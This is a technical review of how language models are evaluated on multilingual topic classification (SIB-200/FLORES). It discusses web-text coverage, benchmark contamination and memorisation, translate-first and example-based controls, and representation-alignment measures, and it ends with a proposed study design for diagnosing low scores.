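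### Web text and GPT-4o's scores

Azime and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores in 14 African languages, relative to English, with the amount of text in each language in FineWeb2, a public web corpus. African languages make up less than 0.5% of its documents, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the languages:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

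The correlation was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation. With 14 languages, 0.85 means that a language's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about two places. Swahili, which has the most text of the 14, scored highest, and Wolof was among the lowest on both measures.

Azime and colleagues advise caution because there are only 14 languages. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.57 to 0.95 for topic classification and 0.15 to 0.88 for translation. These intervals are valid only if the languages are independent observations. Eight of them are Bantu languages, and two of those, Zulu and Xhosa, are especially close, so the true uncertainty is greater.

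The correlation supports using web text to predict which African languages GPT-4o will handle badly. It doesn't show how much a score would rise if OpenAI added more text. Azime and colleagues point to other causes for unexpectedly low translation scores, namely tokenisation for Amharic and flaws in the FLORES data for Yoruba.

### Why 200 languages are not 200 separate tests

Languages with little web text tend to differ from English in many other ways. N'Ko, for example, has little text and its own script, tokenizers split its words into many tokens, and it belongs to a family that models handle poorly. Languages with little text may also have fewer experienced translators, so their test sentences may be translated less well. A correlation between coverage and scores includes the effects of all these differences.

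Few languages break the link between training coverage and language family, so statistical adjustment can do little to separate their effects. XLM-R covers 50 of the 79 Indo-European languages in SIB-200 but only two of the 34 Atlantic-Congo languages. Comparing covered with uncovered languages therefore largely means comparing Indo-European languages with others. Grouping languages by resource class doesn't remove this problem. Adelani and colleagues found that African languages scored lowest within each class, and in class 0 they were at least 20% behind languages from other continents.

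Related languages also repeat much of the same evidence. Suppose that the scores of m related languages all have a correlation of r with each other. Their average is then only as informative as the average of this many independent languages:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the scores of 34 languages have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as two independent languages (34 / 17.5). The correlation is invented, but the example shows how a study of 200 languages can provide much less evidence than its size suggests. Researchers can partly allow for this by comparing languages within families, or by checking whether a statistical model fitted to some families can predict scores in a family left out of the fitting.

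### Adding a language to the same model

A better way to isolate coverage is to test the same model before and after training it on text in a language, since the script, translations and tokeniser stay the same. SIB-200 has a similar comparison between XLM-R and AfroXLMR, which is XLM-R after further training on text in 17 African languages, some of which were new to the model. Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same labelled sentences.

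| Language | Included in the further training? | XLM-R | AfroXLMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | yes | 48.0% | 84.2% |
| Yoruba | yes | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Northern Sotho | no, but Southern Sotho was | 54.8% | 80.7% |
| Tswana | no, but Southern Sotho was | 58.5% | 79.4% |
| Ewe | no | 56.4% | 59.5% |
| Akan | no | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Dinka | no | 61.0% | 60.9% |

Scores rose by an average of 27 points in the eight languages that were new to the model. They hardly changed in Ewe, Akan and Dinka, so the further training did not simply make the model better at everything. Northern Sotho and Tswana gained over 20 points each, probably because both are close to Southern Sotho. These results are much stronger evidence that coverage affects scores than any of the correlations.

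Later versions of AfroXLMR added more languages, including Akan, whose score rose to 74.9%. But their training data included FLORES-200, the source of the test sentences, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning Akan.

AfroXLMR is a fine-tuned classifier, so it can't give invalid answers or misread an instruction. A prompted model can do both, so it may not gain as much. Researchers could test this by training one copy of an open chat model on Ewe text and another on the same amount of text in an unrelated language, with FLORES excluded from both. They would then give both copies the same Ewe test, using several prompt templates. Repeating this with different amounts of text, and with Bible verses in place of news, would show how much Ewe text the model needs and how much the kind of text matters.

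## What a high score does not show

Further training on Kinyarwanda text raised XLM-R's score in that language by 36 points, which is good evidence that it learned some Kinyarwanda. Most published high scores have no such before-and-after comparison. Without one, a high score may come partly from a few words that indicate the right label, or from test sentences that were in the model's training data. The score also leaves open whether the model can do anything else in the language.

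### How much the words alone give away

A single word can reveal a sentence's topic. The Haitian Creole sentence about the football match contains the word "match", which is spelled the same in English. A real news sentence might also name a well-known player.

The n-gram classifier that Adelani and colleagues trained on SIB-200 shows that such fragments are often enough to identify a sentence's topic. From about 700 labelled sentences in a language, it could learn that certain fragments tend to occur in sentences about sport, but it could not work out who won a match. It still averaged 62.8% over the language families, from 53.7% for Quechuan to 73.8% for Japonic, and scored 59.9% in English.

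A prompted model gets no labelled examples, so we shouldn't expect it to reach 62.8% in every language. But it has learned words from far more text than 700 sentences, and could score well above that figure by recognising words alone. Even a score of 85% is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a language's grammar. The evidence is weaker still because dropping confusing topics such as "nature" probably left topics that are easier to tell apart by vocabulary.

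In the final round of building their reading-comprehension test, Bandarkar and colleagues removed about 20% of the questions because simple strategies could solve them. They then trained a classifier using only which words occurred, not their order. It answered 28% of the English questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The same kind of classifier reached 44% on MCTest, an older reading test.

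A model that recognises the Luo word for "election" knows some Luo, but it may know none if it recognises only a president's name. XLM-R's results give a rough idea of how much names and loanwords alone can raise a score. With English labels only, it scored 32.7% in Ewe, which was absent from its training data, and 25.9% in N'Ko, whose script its tokeniser mostly can't represent. Names and loanwords in Latin letters may have lifted its Ewe score about eight points above the 25% it would get by always giving the same answer. A large current model recognises many more names than XLM-R and could gain more from them.

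### Shuffled words and hidden names

Shuffling the words in a text and checking whether a model's answers change can show whether the model relies on word order. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, did this for several English language-understanding tasks and found that between 75% and 90% of the correct answers from fine-tuned BERT classifiers stayed the same. *ShufText* (2021) reports that shuffling had very little effect on common text-classification datasets, which are closer to SIB-200 than those tasks are. But Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found a variety of other tasks that do require word order.

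There seems to be no published experiment that shuffles words or hides names in a multilingual topic test. The closest is *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets* (Manafi and Krishnaswamy, 2024). They paired 13 smaller languages with larger ones, such as Asturian with Spanish, and fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R to choose which of four titles belonged to a section of a Wikipedia article. They then took words that both languages share and replaced them with similar words found only in the smaller language. A fall in the score would be hard to interpret, because their automatic method can change the meaning. Their English illustrations include "lawyer" for "journalist" and "males" for "hijackers". In a separate task, finding names in text, models transferred better between languages that had more names in common.

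A test on SIB-200 would need four versions of each sentence:

1. the original
2. the same words in random order
3. the sentence with a neutral placeholder for every name, number and word that looks the same in English
4. only those names, numbers and shared words, with everything else removed

The fourth version would be the most informative. If Gemini 2.0 Flash could label 60% of the Luo sentences from names and numbers alone, a score of 74% on the full sentences would be weak evidence that it understands Luo. The second and third versions need an English comparison, since hiding names, which people also use to recognise a topic, makes the task harder in any language. Shuffling the words also removes less information in languages that mark a word's role with endings. Because the sentences are parallel, software could find the names in English and then look for them in the translation, although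 languages in other scripts would require transliteration or a speaker's help.

### Luo on three tasks

Beyene and colleagues ran several tasks on FLORES text, including topic classification. The table gives Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores. The Nilotic figures probably cover Luo alone.

| Task | Nilotic | Atlantic-Congo | Indo-European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classification, accuracy | 74.0% | 80.7% | 88.3% |
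| Reading comprehension, accuracy | 58.0% | 73.4% | 87.8% |
| Translation into English, chrF++ | 39.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |

The translation scores are not percentages of correct answers. chrF++ measures how much a translation overlaps with a human reference translation. A program counts the sequences of one to six characters, the single words and the word pairs that the two have in common. If P is the share of the model's sequences that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the model's translation, then in simplified form

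chrF++ = 100 × 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

A good translation can use different words from the reference, so even excellent ones score far below 100. Gemini's score of 39.9 is useful to compare with its 65.2 for Indo-European languages, but it does not mean that Gemini translated 40% of the sentences correctly.

The two accuracies also have different chance levels, 14.3% on topics and 25% on reading. Measured from chance, Gemini keeps about 81% of its Indo-European performance on topics in Nilotic but only about 53% on reading, so a reader who saw only the topic score would expect too much of its reading performance. One would expect this gap if Gemini recognises many Luo words but often misses how they fit together.

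Part of the reading gap may come from how the answers were scored. Gemini scored only 73.5% on reading in the Uralic family (Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian in SIB-200), although its topic and translation scores there were close to the Indo-European ones. Poor command of Finnish or Hungarian is unlikely to explain this. The reading template included an instruction to choose the correct answer but no instruction to give only its letter, so the scoring program may have missed some answers.

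### An average for the Americas and Oceania

The regional results include a task on which the Americas and Oceania fall far behind. It is natural language inference, the three-label sentence-pair task that IrokoBench also includes. These are again Gemini's scores:

| Region | Topics | Reading | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 74.9% | 77.0% | 64.2% |
| Americas and Oceania | 82.9% | 80.7% | 46.8% |
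| Western, northern and southern Europe | 88.2% | 87.2% | 83.6% |

Scores for languages of the Americas and Oceania are eight points higher than for African languages on topic classification, but 17 points lower on inference. Beyene and colleagues suggest the choice of languages as a possible reason. The topic data, SIB-200, has few languages from the Americas and Oceania, and they include creoles such as Haitian Creole, which gets much of its vocabulary from French. The inference data has 11, including Otomi and Wixarika, two indigenous languages of Mexico with very little digital text.

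The two datasets differ in both task and languages, so the table can't show how much each affects the scores. Comparing the scores for Aymara, Guarani and Quechua, which are in both datasets, would separate the two effects. Without that comparison, 82.9% is best read as an average for the few languages in SIB-200, not as a reason to expect a similar score in Otomi.

### Having seen the sentences, and having seen the labels

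A high score can also come from contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. The public FLORES sentences have been online in about 200 languages since 2022, and the SIB-200 labels since 2023. Because every language has the same sentences, material in one language could help in others. What a model gains depends on what it saw:

| In the training data | Possible effect on the topic score in Luo |
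|---|---|
| The English test sentence | A name in the Luo version may lead the model to recall the English text |
| The Luo test sentence | Probably little, since a few hundred sentences teach a model little Luo |
| Both, as a translation pair | The model may link this Luo sentence to its English meaning without knowing much Luo |
| The English test sentence with its label | A model that recalls the sentence may also recall the label |
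| Other SIB-200 sentences with labels | The model learns how the annotators used the labels, which could help in every language |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are unlikely to have memorised most of the test's labels. A model that had memorised them should score close to 100% in English, but these three scored between about 87% and 93%. They may still have learned from some labelled examples, and the scores do not show whether they had seen the sentences.

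Vico and Libovický collected new Piedmontese translations through an online questionnaire, so their best model's score of 0.82 almost certainly doesn't come from memorised Piedmontese test sentences. The model could still have seen the Italian and English versions and the labels, which were already public.

### Evidence that models have seen FLORES

BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, is the clearest case of a model tested on sentences it was trained on. Its documentation lists FLORES-200 among the data used to fine-tune it for translation, so Bandarkar and colleagues left it out of their analysis. The two 2024 studies by Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues included it in their tests on SIB-200, which takes its sentences from FLORES-200.

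For other models the evidence is indirect. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, compared the probability a model gave to a dataset's examples in their published order with the probability it gave to shuffled versions. A model that has never seen the published file should not give its order a higher probability. All seven models they tested did so for FLORES. These models come from only four families, and all are now old. The method also shows only that a dataset was in the training data, not how much of it a model memorized or whether this raised any score.

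Uppadhyay and colleagues reached a very different result in October 2026 with a method called STAMP. They had a language model paraphrase each test item nine times and checked whether seven recent models did better on the original wording. For FLORES, the test flagged 1.2% of model-language pairs. Chance alone could produce that many at the 5% significance level they used, so the result is not evidence of contamination. But the method needs good paraphrases, which are harder to generate in low-resource languages. They warn that finding less contamination in those languages may only reflect a weaker test.

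The two results are compatible if models were trained on FLORES text without memorising it. Llama 3.1 8B fits this description. The 2024 test flagged it, but *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) used its instruction-tuned version as an uncontaminated control and found little sign that it had memorised the translations.

Exposure can also differ greatly between languages. Arnett and colleagues searched one multilingual training collection, whose creators had tried to exclude FLORES, for the first ten tokens of each FLORES sentence. They found no matches in 72% of 208 languages, but 7,155 matches in Samoan. A good score in Samoan from a model trained on that collection would need more checking than one in most other languages. Developers rarely help with such checks, and 87% of the 23 recent model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited included no contamination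 analysis.

### Leakage from one language to another

Tan and colleagues tested whether a model can output text it memorised in one language when the input is in another. They had BLOOMZ and Llama translate 997 FLORES sentences between 15 languages and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation, from 0 to 100. BLOOMZ scored between 40 and 90 when translating into eight of the languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On other texts, its translations from English into those three scored close to zero, so its high FLORES scores came from reproducing memorised text.

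BLOOMZ could do this even when the input was in a language it had not been trained on. It scored above 10 when translating from Ewe and Maori into a few languages, higher than Llama did. It also recalled some Tamil text from badly garbled versions of the source sentences. Tan and colleagues noticed that the garbled versions still contained the original names. When they replaced all the names, BLOOMZ's scores fell by 10 to 20 points and Llama's by about 10. Much of this fall is unrelated to memory, because they still compared the output with the old reference, which contains the original names. Only the extra fall for BLOOMZ suggests that names help to trigger recall.

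They also fine-tuned Llama on FLORES translations between English and ten other languages until it had memorised them. BLEU then rose by up to 16 points in most of the directions it had not been trained on, such as French to Tamil, because the model had become better at reproducing the test text. Its translations had become worse, as shown by a second measure, which compares meaning instead of wording and fell in nearly all directions.

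If a name in an Ewe sentence can lead a model to reproduce a memorised translation, it may also lead the model to recall enough of the content to identify the topic. Tan and colleagues did not test this. Both models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and BLOOMZ is an extreme case because its developers trained it directly on FLORES.

Newer open models seem to depend much less on the exact sentences. In *Cultivar*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) adapted 200 FLORES sentences to each of 27 combinations of language and place, such as Yoruba in Nigeria. They used GPT-5.5 to replace names and other local details, and people who knew the language and the place checked the results. Unlike Tan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues changed the English reference to match. Most of the 32 models' scores changed by no more than two BLEU points, but two models lost more than eight, possibly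 because they had overfitted FLORES. The models' ranking hardly changed.

Researchers could also use this dataset to test topic classification. Replacing a German politician with a Nigerian one should not change a sentence's topic, so they could give each adapted sentence the SIB-200 label of its original, where one exists. A model that classified the originals much better than the adapted sentences would be relying on familiar names or on memory of the originals. The test would include few sentences about health or science, because Chen and colleagues mostly left those out.

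### Language ability and other skills

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that popular multilingual tests mostly measure something other than language. They compared two versions of each of three large open models, one that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. The six versions ranked in nearly the same order on a translated mathematics competition as on an English one, with a correlation of 0.94. For multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge, the correlation with an English knowledge test was 0.83. Neither multilingual test predicted how users rated the models' answers in languages other than English, with correlations of −0.09 and −0.26.

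In a review of one Qwen3 model's errors on mathematics problems, every mistake in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning rather than from misunderstanding the question.

An alternative is round-trip translation, in which a model translates an English text into another language, or through several in turn, and then back into English. Another language model compares the result with the original. This method needs no human translations, and the second model only has to read English. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.94 with user ratings.

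With six models, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by a single swap of neighbours, and agreement that close is unlikely to be chance. The correlations near zero are less certain, because six models are too few to rule out a moderate positive relationship. The user ratings covered seven languages, including French, Chinese and Korean, but no low-resource languages.

The argument applies only partly to topic classification, which the study did not test. Labelling a sentence as sports takes no mathematics and little specialised knowledge. Besides knowledge of the language, it involves following the instruction, recognising names and guessing how the annotators used the labels. These other skills probably account for most of the differences in score between strong models in English or French, so a two-point lead in French is weak evidence that a model knows French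 better. In low-resource languages, scores do seem to depend on knowledge of the language, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's large lead over GPT-4.1 in Efik suggests.

Users also need models to write well in their language, which a high score does not show because a topic test never requires a sentence in it. In Vico and Libovický's tests, translations from Piedmontese into Italian averaged about 62 on chrF++ for one set of sentences, higher than translations from French or English. When the models translated into Piedmontese, their output was further from the reference than the untranslated Italian sentences were. The two languages are similar enough that a model may rely largely on Italian to interpret Piedmontese, which would also explain the good topic scores. The writing scores are probably too low, however, because Piedmontese speakers spell in different ways and chrF++ penalises a correct translation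 whose spelling differs from the reference.

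## Comparisons that separate the possible causes of a low score

A high score can overstate how well a model handles a language, and a low score can understate it. Suppose a model labels 60% of the Yoruba sentences correctly with one template and 80% with another. Its weights are the same in both runs, so it could do the task at about 80% all along. A score is therefore evidence of a minimum:

capability ≥ the highest score under any reasonable procedure

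Chance inflates the highest of many scores, so it needs to be confirmed on new sentences. A procedure is also unreasonable if it supplies the ability the model lacks. For example, an evaluator who uses a separate system to translate a Yoruba sentence into English, then gives the model the translation, learns nothing about the model's Yoruba.

An evaluator can investigate a low score by changing one part of the procedure at a time and seeing whether the score improves. If changes that should have helped make no difference, the best explanation is that the model lacks the capability, although no number of low scores can prove that a higher one is impossible.

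### GPT-4 in Basque

Adelani and colleagues found that Basque had the largest drop of any language family between trained classifiers and prompted models.

| | English | Basque | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 71.8% | 55.3% | 16.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 76.6% | 53.1% | 23.5 |
| XLM-R, trained on English labels | 92.1% | 89.2% | 2.9 |

XLM-R classified 182 of the 204 Basque sentences correctly (89.2%) after training only on labelled English sentences. It scored the same after training on Basque instead, and between 88.9% and 90.0% after training on French, Chinese or Arabic. The Basque translations must be good enough to classify, and the copied labels must fit nearly all of them. Bad test items can't explain much of GPT-4's drop from English to Basque, because XLM-R lost 2.9 points on the same items and GPT-4 lost 23.5. That leaves about 21 points for causes specific to GPT-4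 or to the way it was prompted.

That still leaves most of the possible causes. GPT-4 may have learned too little Basque, it may have answered "yes" or the Basque "bai" to a template that reads like a yes-or-no question, or the tokeniser may have cut Basque words into unhelpful pieces. A simple lack of knowledge seems less likely because GPT-4 was 21 points ahead of GPT-3.5 in Georgian and 12 points ahead in the Uralic languages, but no better in Basque. It would be odd if the newer model's knowledge had improved so much in Georgian and not at all in Basque. Reading the replies would probably have shown the cause.

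### The same sentences in English

The easiest control is to run the same template on the English originals. If the English score is also low, the labels, the template or the scoring rule is probably at fault, because current models know English well. A good English score does not rule out a problem with the template, since a template can work in English and fail in Amharic, as happened with Gemini 1.5 Pro on sentence pairs.

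Comparing results sentence by sentence is more useful here than comparing totals. Suppose a model classifies 180 of 204 sentences correctly in English, and 120 of those 180 correctly in Yoruba. Leaving out the 24 sentences it got wrong in English removes most of the effect of debatable labels. Its 67% Yoruba accuracy on the other 180 is therefore a better measure of the effect of changing the language than its Yoruba accuracy on all 204.

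### Letting the model translate first

In translate-first prompting, the model translates the sentence into English and then classifies its own translation. If this raises a low score close to the English score, the model could understand the sentences well enough but did not use that ability when prompted directly. A model that has memorised FLORES might instead recall the English original, so a large gain needs to be checked on sentences it has not seen.

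There seems to be no published test of this kind on SIB-200. *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It gave DeepSeek-V3.1 multiple-choice knowledge questions in ten languages. The model answered each question both directly and from a machine translation into English, which it had apparently produced itself.

| Language | Direct | Translated first |
|---|---|---|
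| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| Korean | 36.1% | 84.8% |

The direct score in Yoruba is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but the model could answer most of the questions after translating them. Even poor translations helped. Translating first raised accuracy by 14.2 points on the tenth of questions with the worst translations, compared with 9.3 points on all questions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the worst translations coming mostly from low-resource languages, where direct prompting is weakest.

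They attribute the low Korean score to a severe shortage of Korean in the training data, but their other results make this unlikely. The more likely cause is the direct Korean prompt or the program that read the answers to it. In a second table, direct prompting in Korean scored 36.7%, while a prompt that made the model reason in Korean before answering scored 77.6% without translation. Making the model reason in Yoruba first raised the Yoruba score only from 45.2% to 46.4%, while translation raised it to 64.0%. (The table lists the model as Llama 3.3 70B, although the averages fit DeepSeek better. The comparison holds for either.)

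Topic classification may gain less from translation than exam questions do, because a model can often identify the topic without understanding every word. *Beyond English* (2025) tested translating separate parts of the prompt. In natural language inference, also a classification task, translating the input text had almost no correlation with the score in Arabic or Chinese (−0.01 in both). However, these are well-resourced languages, and Wu and colleagues also found little change in such languages.

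### Reading the translations

Anyone who knows English can also check the model's translations against the original SIB-200 sentences. If a model translates a Basque sentence as a report of a football match but labels the Basque version "politics", poor understanding of Basque did not cause the error. Asking the model to explain the sentence in English serves the same purpose. If several strong models produce the same wrong translation, the test sentence itself may be wrong. Such agreement could have exposed the mistranslated Jinghpaw sentence about protesters.

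A bad translation is harder to interpret. Kalejaiye and colleagues had three bilingual native speakers per language rate 50 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's translations into English. The table shows the average ratings, on what is normally a 100-point scale, next to the model's accuracy at topic classification. The model had ten solved examples for each task.

| Language | Rating of translations | Topic accuracy |
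|---|---|---|
| Efik | 51.1 | 78.4% |
| Ibibio | 16.8 | 79.4% |
| Anaang | 9.4 | 72.6% |

Gemini did best on topic classification in Ibibio, although the raters thought its Ibibio translations were very poor. A model can evidently identify the topic of many sentences that it can't translate, so a failed translation alone doesn't explain a wrong label.

The Anaang rating may also be too low. Gemini's chrF++ score for translating Anaang into English was 31.8 without examples, 26.7 with ten and 11.4 with twenty. Adding examples can't have removed the model's knowledge of Anaang, so the longer prompts must have interfered with its output. The control, like the original test, therefore shows only the minimum the model can do.

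### Adding solved examples

Solved examples can clarify the task without teaching the model much of the language. In *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance*, Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues (2025) tested 14 versions of XGLM, BLOOM and BLOOMZ on SIB-200 in 204 languages. Without examples, scores hardly changed as the models grew from about 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, but with two examples per label, scores rose steadily with model size. The zero-shot results alone would have suggested that the larger models were no more capable.

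These models are old, and the smallest ones often did worse with examples. Still, the contrast with translation fits the idea that the examples mainly clarified the classification task. When Pokharel and colleagues asked the same models to translate FLORES sentences into English, examples lowered the scores of two of the three model families and helped the third only slightly.

Pokharel and colleagues wrote their examples in the language of the test sentence. English examples would separate the possible causes better, because a gain in Basque then couldn't come from learning Basque words. If English examples raise the English and Basque scores equally, the labels were probably unclear in both languages. If they raise the Basque score much more, uncertainty about the task was probably lowering that score more. The absence of a gain is only weak evidence that the labels were clear, since examples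 can also lower a score.

### Trained classifiers on the same items

A trained classifier mainly tests the items, as XLM-R did in Basque. If one classifier scores badly, another may do better. When Kalejaiye and colleagues trained several classifiers on labelled Oro sentences, XLM-R scored 46.1%, but AfroXLMR-61L, a version of XLM-R trained further on 61 African languages, scored 66.5%. The Oro sentences are therefore much better than XLM-R's result suggests. For scripts that a classifier's tokeniser can't represent, an n-gram classifier is the safer control.

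Prompted models no longer always score far below fine-tuned ones. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine prompted models with fine-tuned classifiers on 14 test sets in English and five South Slavic languages. The tests covered sentiment, genre and topic in parliamentary speeches, news articles and web pages. English prompts defined each label, and the models answered with a number.

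Among the ten systems, GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.3 and GPT-4o 2.4, ahead of the fine-tuned classifiers at 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 3.5. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues also found that the prompted models did about as well in South Slavic languages as in English. Most of the test sets are not public, which makes contamination less likely. The fine-tuned classifiers beat most prompted models on topic and genre, where the annotators followed detailed guidelines. Even so, prompting need not produce a gap as large as GPT-4's 36 points in Basque, at least in languages with a fair amount of text.

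A trained classifier can also provide weak evidence of what the prompted model has learned. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3 70B to write labelled training texts in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Swahili. They then trained smaller models on these texts or used them as examples in prompts. With as few as 50 generated texts, the smaller models classified the test texts better on average than Llama did. On SIB-200, the gain was up to five points in low- and medium-resource languages, with no gain in English and German.

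If another model can learn the seven topics from Welsh sentences that Llama wrote, Llama can probably identify those topics in Welsh better than its zero-shot score suggests. But this evidence is limited, because the prompt that generated the sentences included ten human-labelled examples, and the smaller models trained on those sentences, such as XLM-R, had already learned some Welsh. Giving Llama the same ten examples when it classifies would make the comparison fairer.

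### Parallel text without labels

Many languages outside SIB-200 have some text with an English translation, such as Bible verses or public notices, but no topic labels. The simplest solution is label projection, which means labelling the English version and copying each label to the matching text in the other language. An evaluator who can't label the whole collection can still check how often the model gives the same answer in both languages. *Found in Translation* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares models' responses across thirty languages in this way, without labelled data, and reports severe inconsistencies in some language families and scripts.

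Agreement limits how far apart the two accuracies can be. Let A be the share of sentences that receive the same answer in both languages. The model can be right in one language and wrong in the other only on the remaining sentences, so

accuracy in English − (1 − A) ≤ accuracy in the other language ≤ accuracy in English + (1 − A)

If a model gives the same answer in another language as in English for 90% of sentences, and 88% of its English answers are right, its accuracy in the other language must be between 78% and 98%. With 50% agreement, the range is 38% to 62%. The evaluator needs the English accuracy to calculate these ranges, and can estimate it from a labelled sample of the English sentences.

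Without that estimate, high agreement can be misleading, because a model that gives every sentence the same label agrees with itself perfectly, however often it is wrong. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) also notes that a model can be consistent across languages and wrong on many questions. *MuBench* (2025), a collection of tests in 61 languages, includes cases where more accurate models were not more consistent. On natural language inference, GPT-4o was less accurate than several open models but at least as consistent. On two sets of hard exam questions, it was more accurate than two Gemma models but less consistent.

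Agreement is in one respect a better measure of comprehension than accuracy. A model that labels the sentence about the heart "health" in both English and Yoruba has probably understood it in both, even if the answer key has "science/technology". The matching labels raise its agreement score, although both count as errors in its accuracy score.

Agreement between templates within one language is weaker evidence. A model that understands the sentences should usually give the same label however the question is worded, but so will a model with a strong bias toward one label. Low agreement may come from a bad template or from guessing. Measuring agreement is most useful for finding languages that need a closer look.

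### Alignment of internal representations

With access to a model's weights, an evaluator can skip the answers altogether. Kargaran and colleagues did this when they compared FLORES with the Bible, using a method they call MEXA. The evaluator feeds in n parallel sentences and turns the model's internal activations for each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Let c(i, j) be the cosine similarity between sentence i in the other language and sentence j in English. Then

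alignment = the share of sentences i for which c(i, i) is larger than every c(i, j) and c(j, i) with j ≠ i

A sentence counts only if it and its translation are each other's closest match. The evaluator calculates the share of sentences that count at each layer of the model and averages the results. Kargaran and colleagues used n = 100 sentences per language. With random vectors, a given pair would have a probability of 1 / (2n − 1), or about 0.5%, of matching, so a high alignment score is very unlikely to occur by chance.

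MEXA correlates strongly with multiple-choice scores, averaged over nine models, which supports using it to rank languages. Its absolute values are harder to use because they depend on how the evaluator combines the layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average alignment on FLORES sentences was 0.40 with the mean over layers and 0.65 with the best layer. Kargaran and colleagues call the method a "rough estimate", and it doesn't work for closed models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. It also can't rule out faulty test items as the cause of a low score, since a bad translation lowers both the alignment and the score.

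Al Ali and colleagues tested 27 ways of measuring alignment in 44 languages and correlated each with SIB-200 scores. The table gives the best correlation for each model.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Ministral's correlations look almost perfect, but its very low Amharic score is also the most extreme outlier. A single language like that can create a strong correlation. Suppose that alignment and score have a correlation of r in the other 43 languages, and that Amharic lies D standard deviations below their average on both. Then

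overall correlation = (43 × r + k) / (43 + k), where k = D² × 43 / 44

With D = 10, adding Amharic raises an r of zero to 0.69 and an r of 0.60 to 0.88. If r were zero, Amharic would have to be about 40 standard deviations away to raise it to 0.97, so alignment probably predicts Ministral's scores in the other languages as well. But Al Ali and colleagues do not appear to report the correlation without Amharic, and it may be no higher than Qwen's.

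Choosing the best of 27 measures also inflates the correlations, and the best measure was not the same for every model. For future comparisons between languages, Al Ali and colleagues recommend a single measure, whose correlations on SIB-200 were between 0.50 and 0.66 for the four Qwen and Gemma models and 0.87 for Ministral's base version. A measure close to MEXA did somewhat better, at 0.59 to 0.84 for the same five models. These figures may be too high for other kinds of text, because the alignment measures and the test both used FLORES sentences, as Al Ali and colleagues point out. At a correlation of 0.6, a measure accounts for only about a third of the variation in scores between languages (0.6² = 0.36), so it can help choose which languages to test first but cannot replace the test.

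### A design for 205 languages

A study that aims to explain low scores, and not only report them, could run as follows.

1. Write five varied templates and fix them in advance, after checking on the 99 English development sentences that each one works. Rotate the label order at random from sentence to sentence.
2. Run all 204 test sentences in all 205 languages with every template. This takes 204 × 205 × 5 = 209,100 calls per model. At about 150 tokens per prompt, that is some 31 million tokens, and more if the tokeniser splits many languages heavily.
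3. Save every reply. For each language, report the mean and spread over templates, the share of valid answers, and the paired comparison with English.
4. Train one classifier on the 701 English training sentences and apply it to every language. Train an n-gram classifier on the labelled sentences of each language. Neither step needs any calls to the model.
5. Select the languages with the largest gaps, say 60. In each, have the model translate the sentences, classify its own translations, and classify the original sentences again after a few solved English examples. This adds 3 × 204 × 60 = 36,720 calls.
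6. Ask native speakers to read a sample of invalid replies, and to relabel the test sentences in languages where the controls conflict.

With a Bonferroni correction for 60 languages, a control has to change the result on at least 12 sentences, or about six points, before the change can count as significant. The controls can therefore explain only large gaps.

| Pattern of results | Likeliest cause | Next check |
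|---|---|---|
| Low in English too | Unclear labels, template or scoring | Add label definitions or examples |
| Many invalid replies that a bilingual reader would accept | Scoring rule | Rescore the saved replies |
| Near the English score with some templates, far below with others | Template | Confirm the better template on new sentences |
| English examples help much more than they do in English | Unclear task | Rewrite the instruction |
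| Low directly, high after the model's own translation | The direct prompt does not draw on what the model knows | Test on sentences with changed names |
| Higher when the text is in another script | Tokeniser, or little training text in the original script | Compare fertility in the two scripts |
| Prompted model and all trained classifiers low | Faulty translations or labels | Native speaker relabels the sentences |
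| Trained classifier high, prompted model low under every control, its translations wrong | Too little knowledge of the language | Train the model further on the language and retest |

A low score in one language can have several causes. Suppose a model scores 87% in English and 45% in another language. Accepting labels in that language raises the score to 52%, a better template then raises it to 61%, and translating the text first raises it to 70%. The evaluation procedure therefore accounts for at least 25 of the 42 points between the two original scores, though each change's share of the 25 might differ if the changes were made in another order. Missing knowledge of the language can account for at most the other 17 points, and some of those may come from bad translations in the test.
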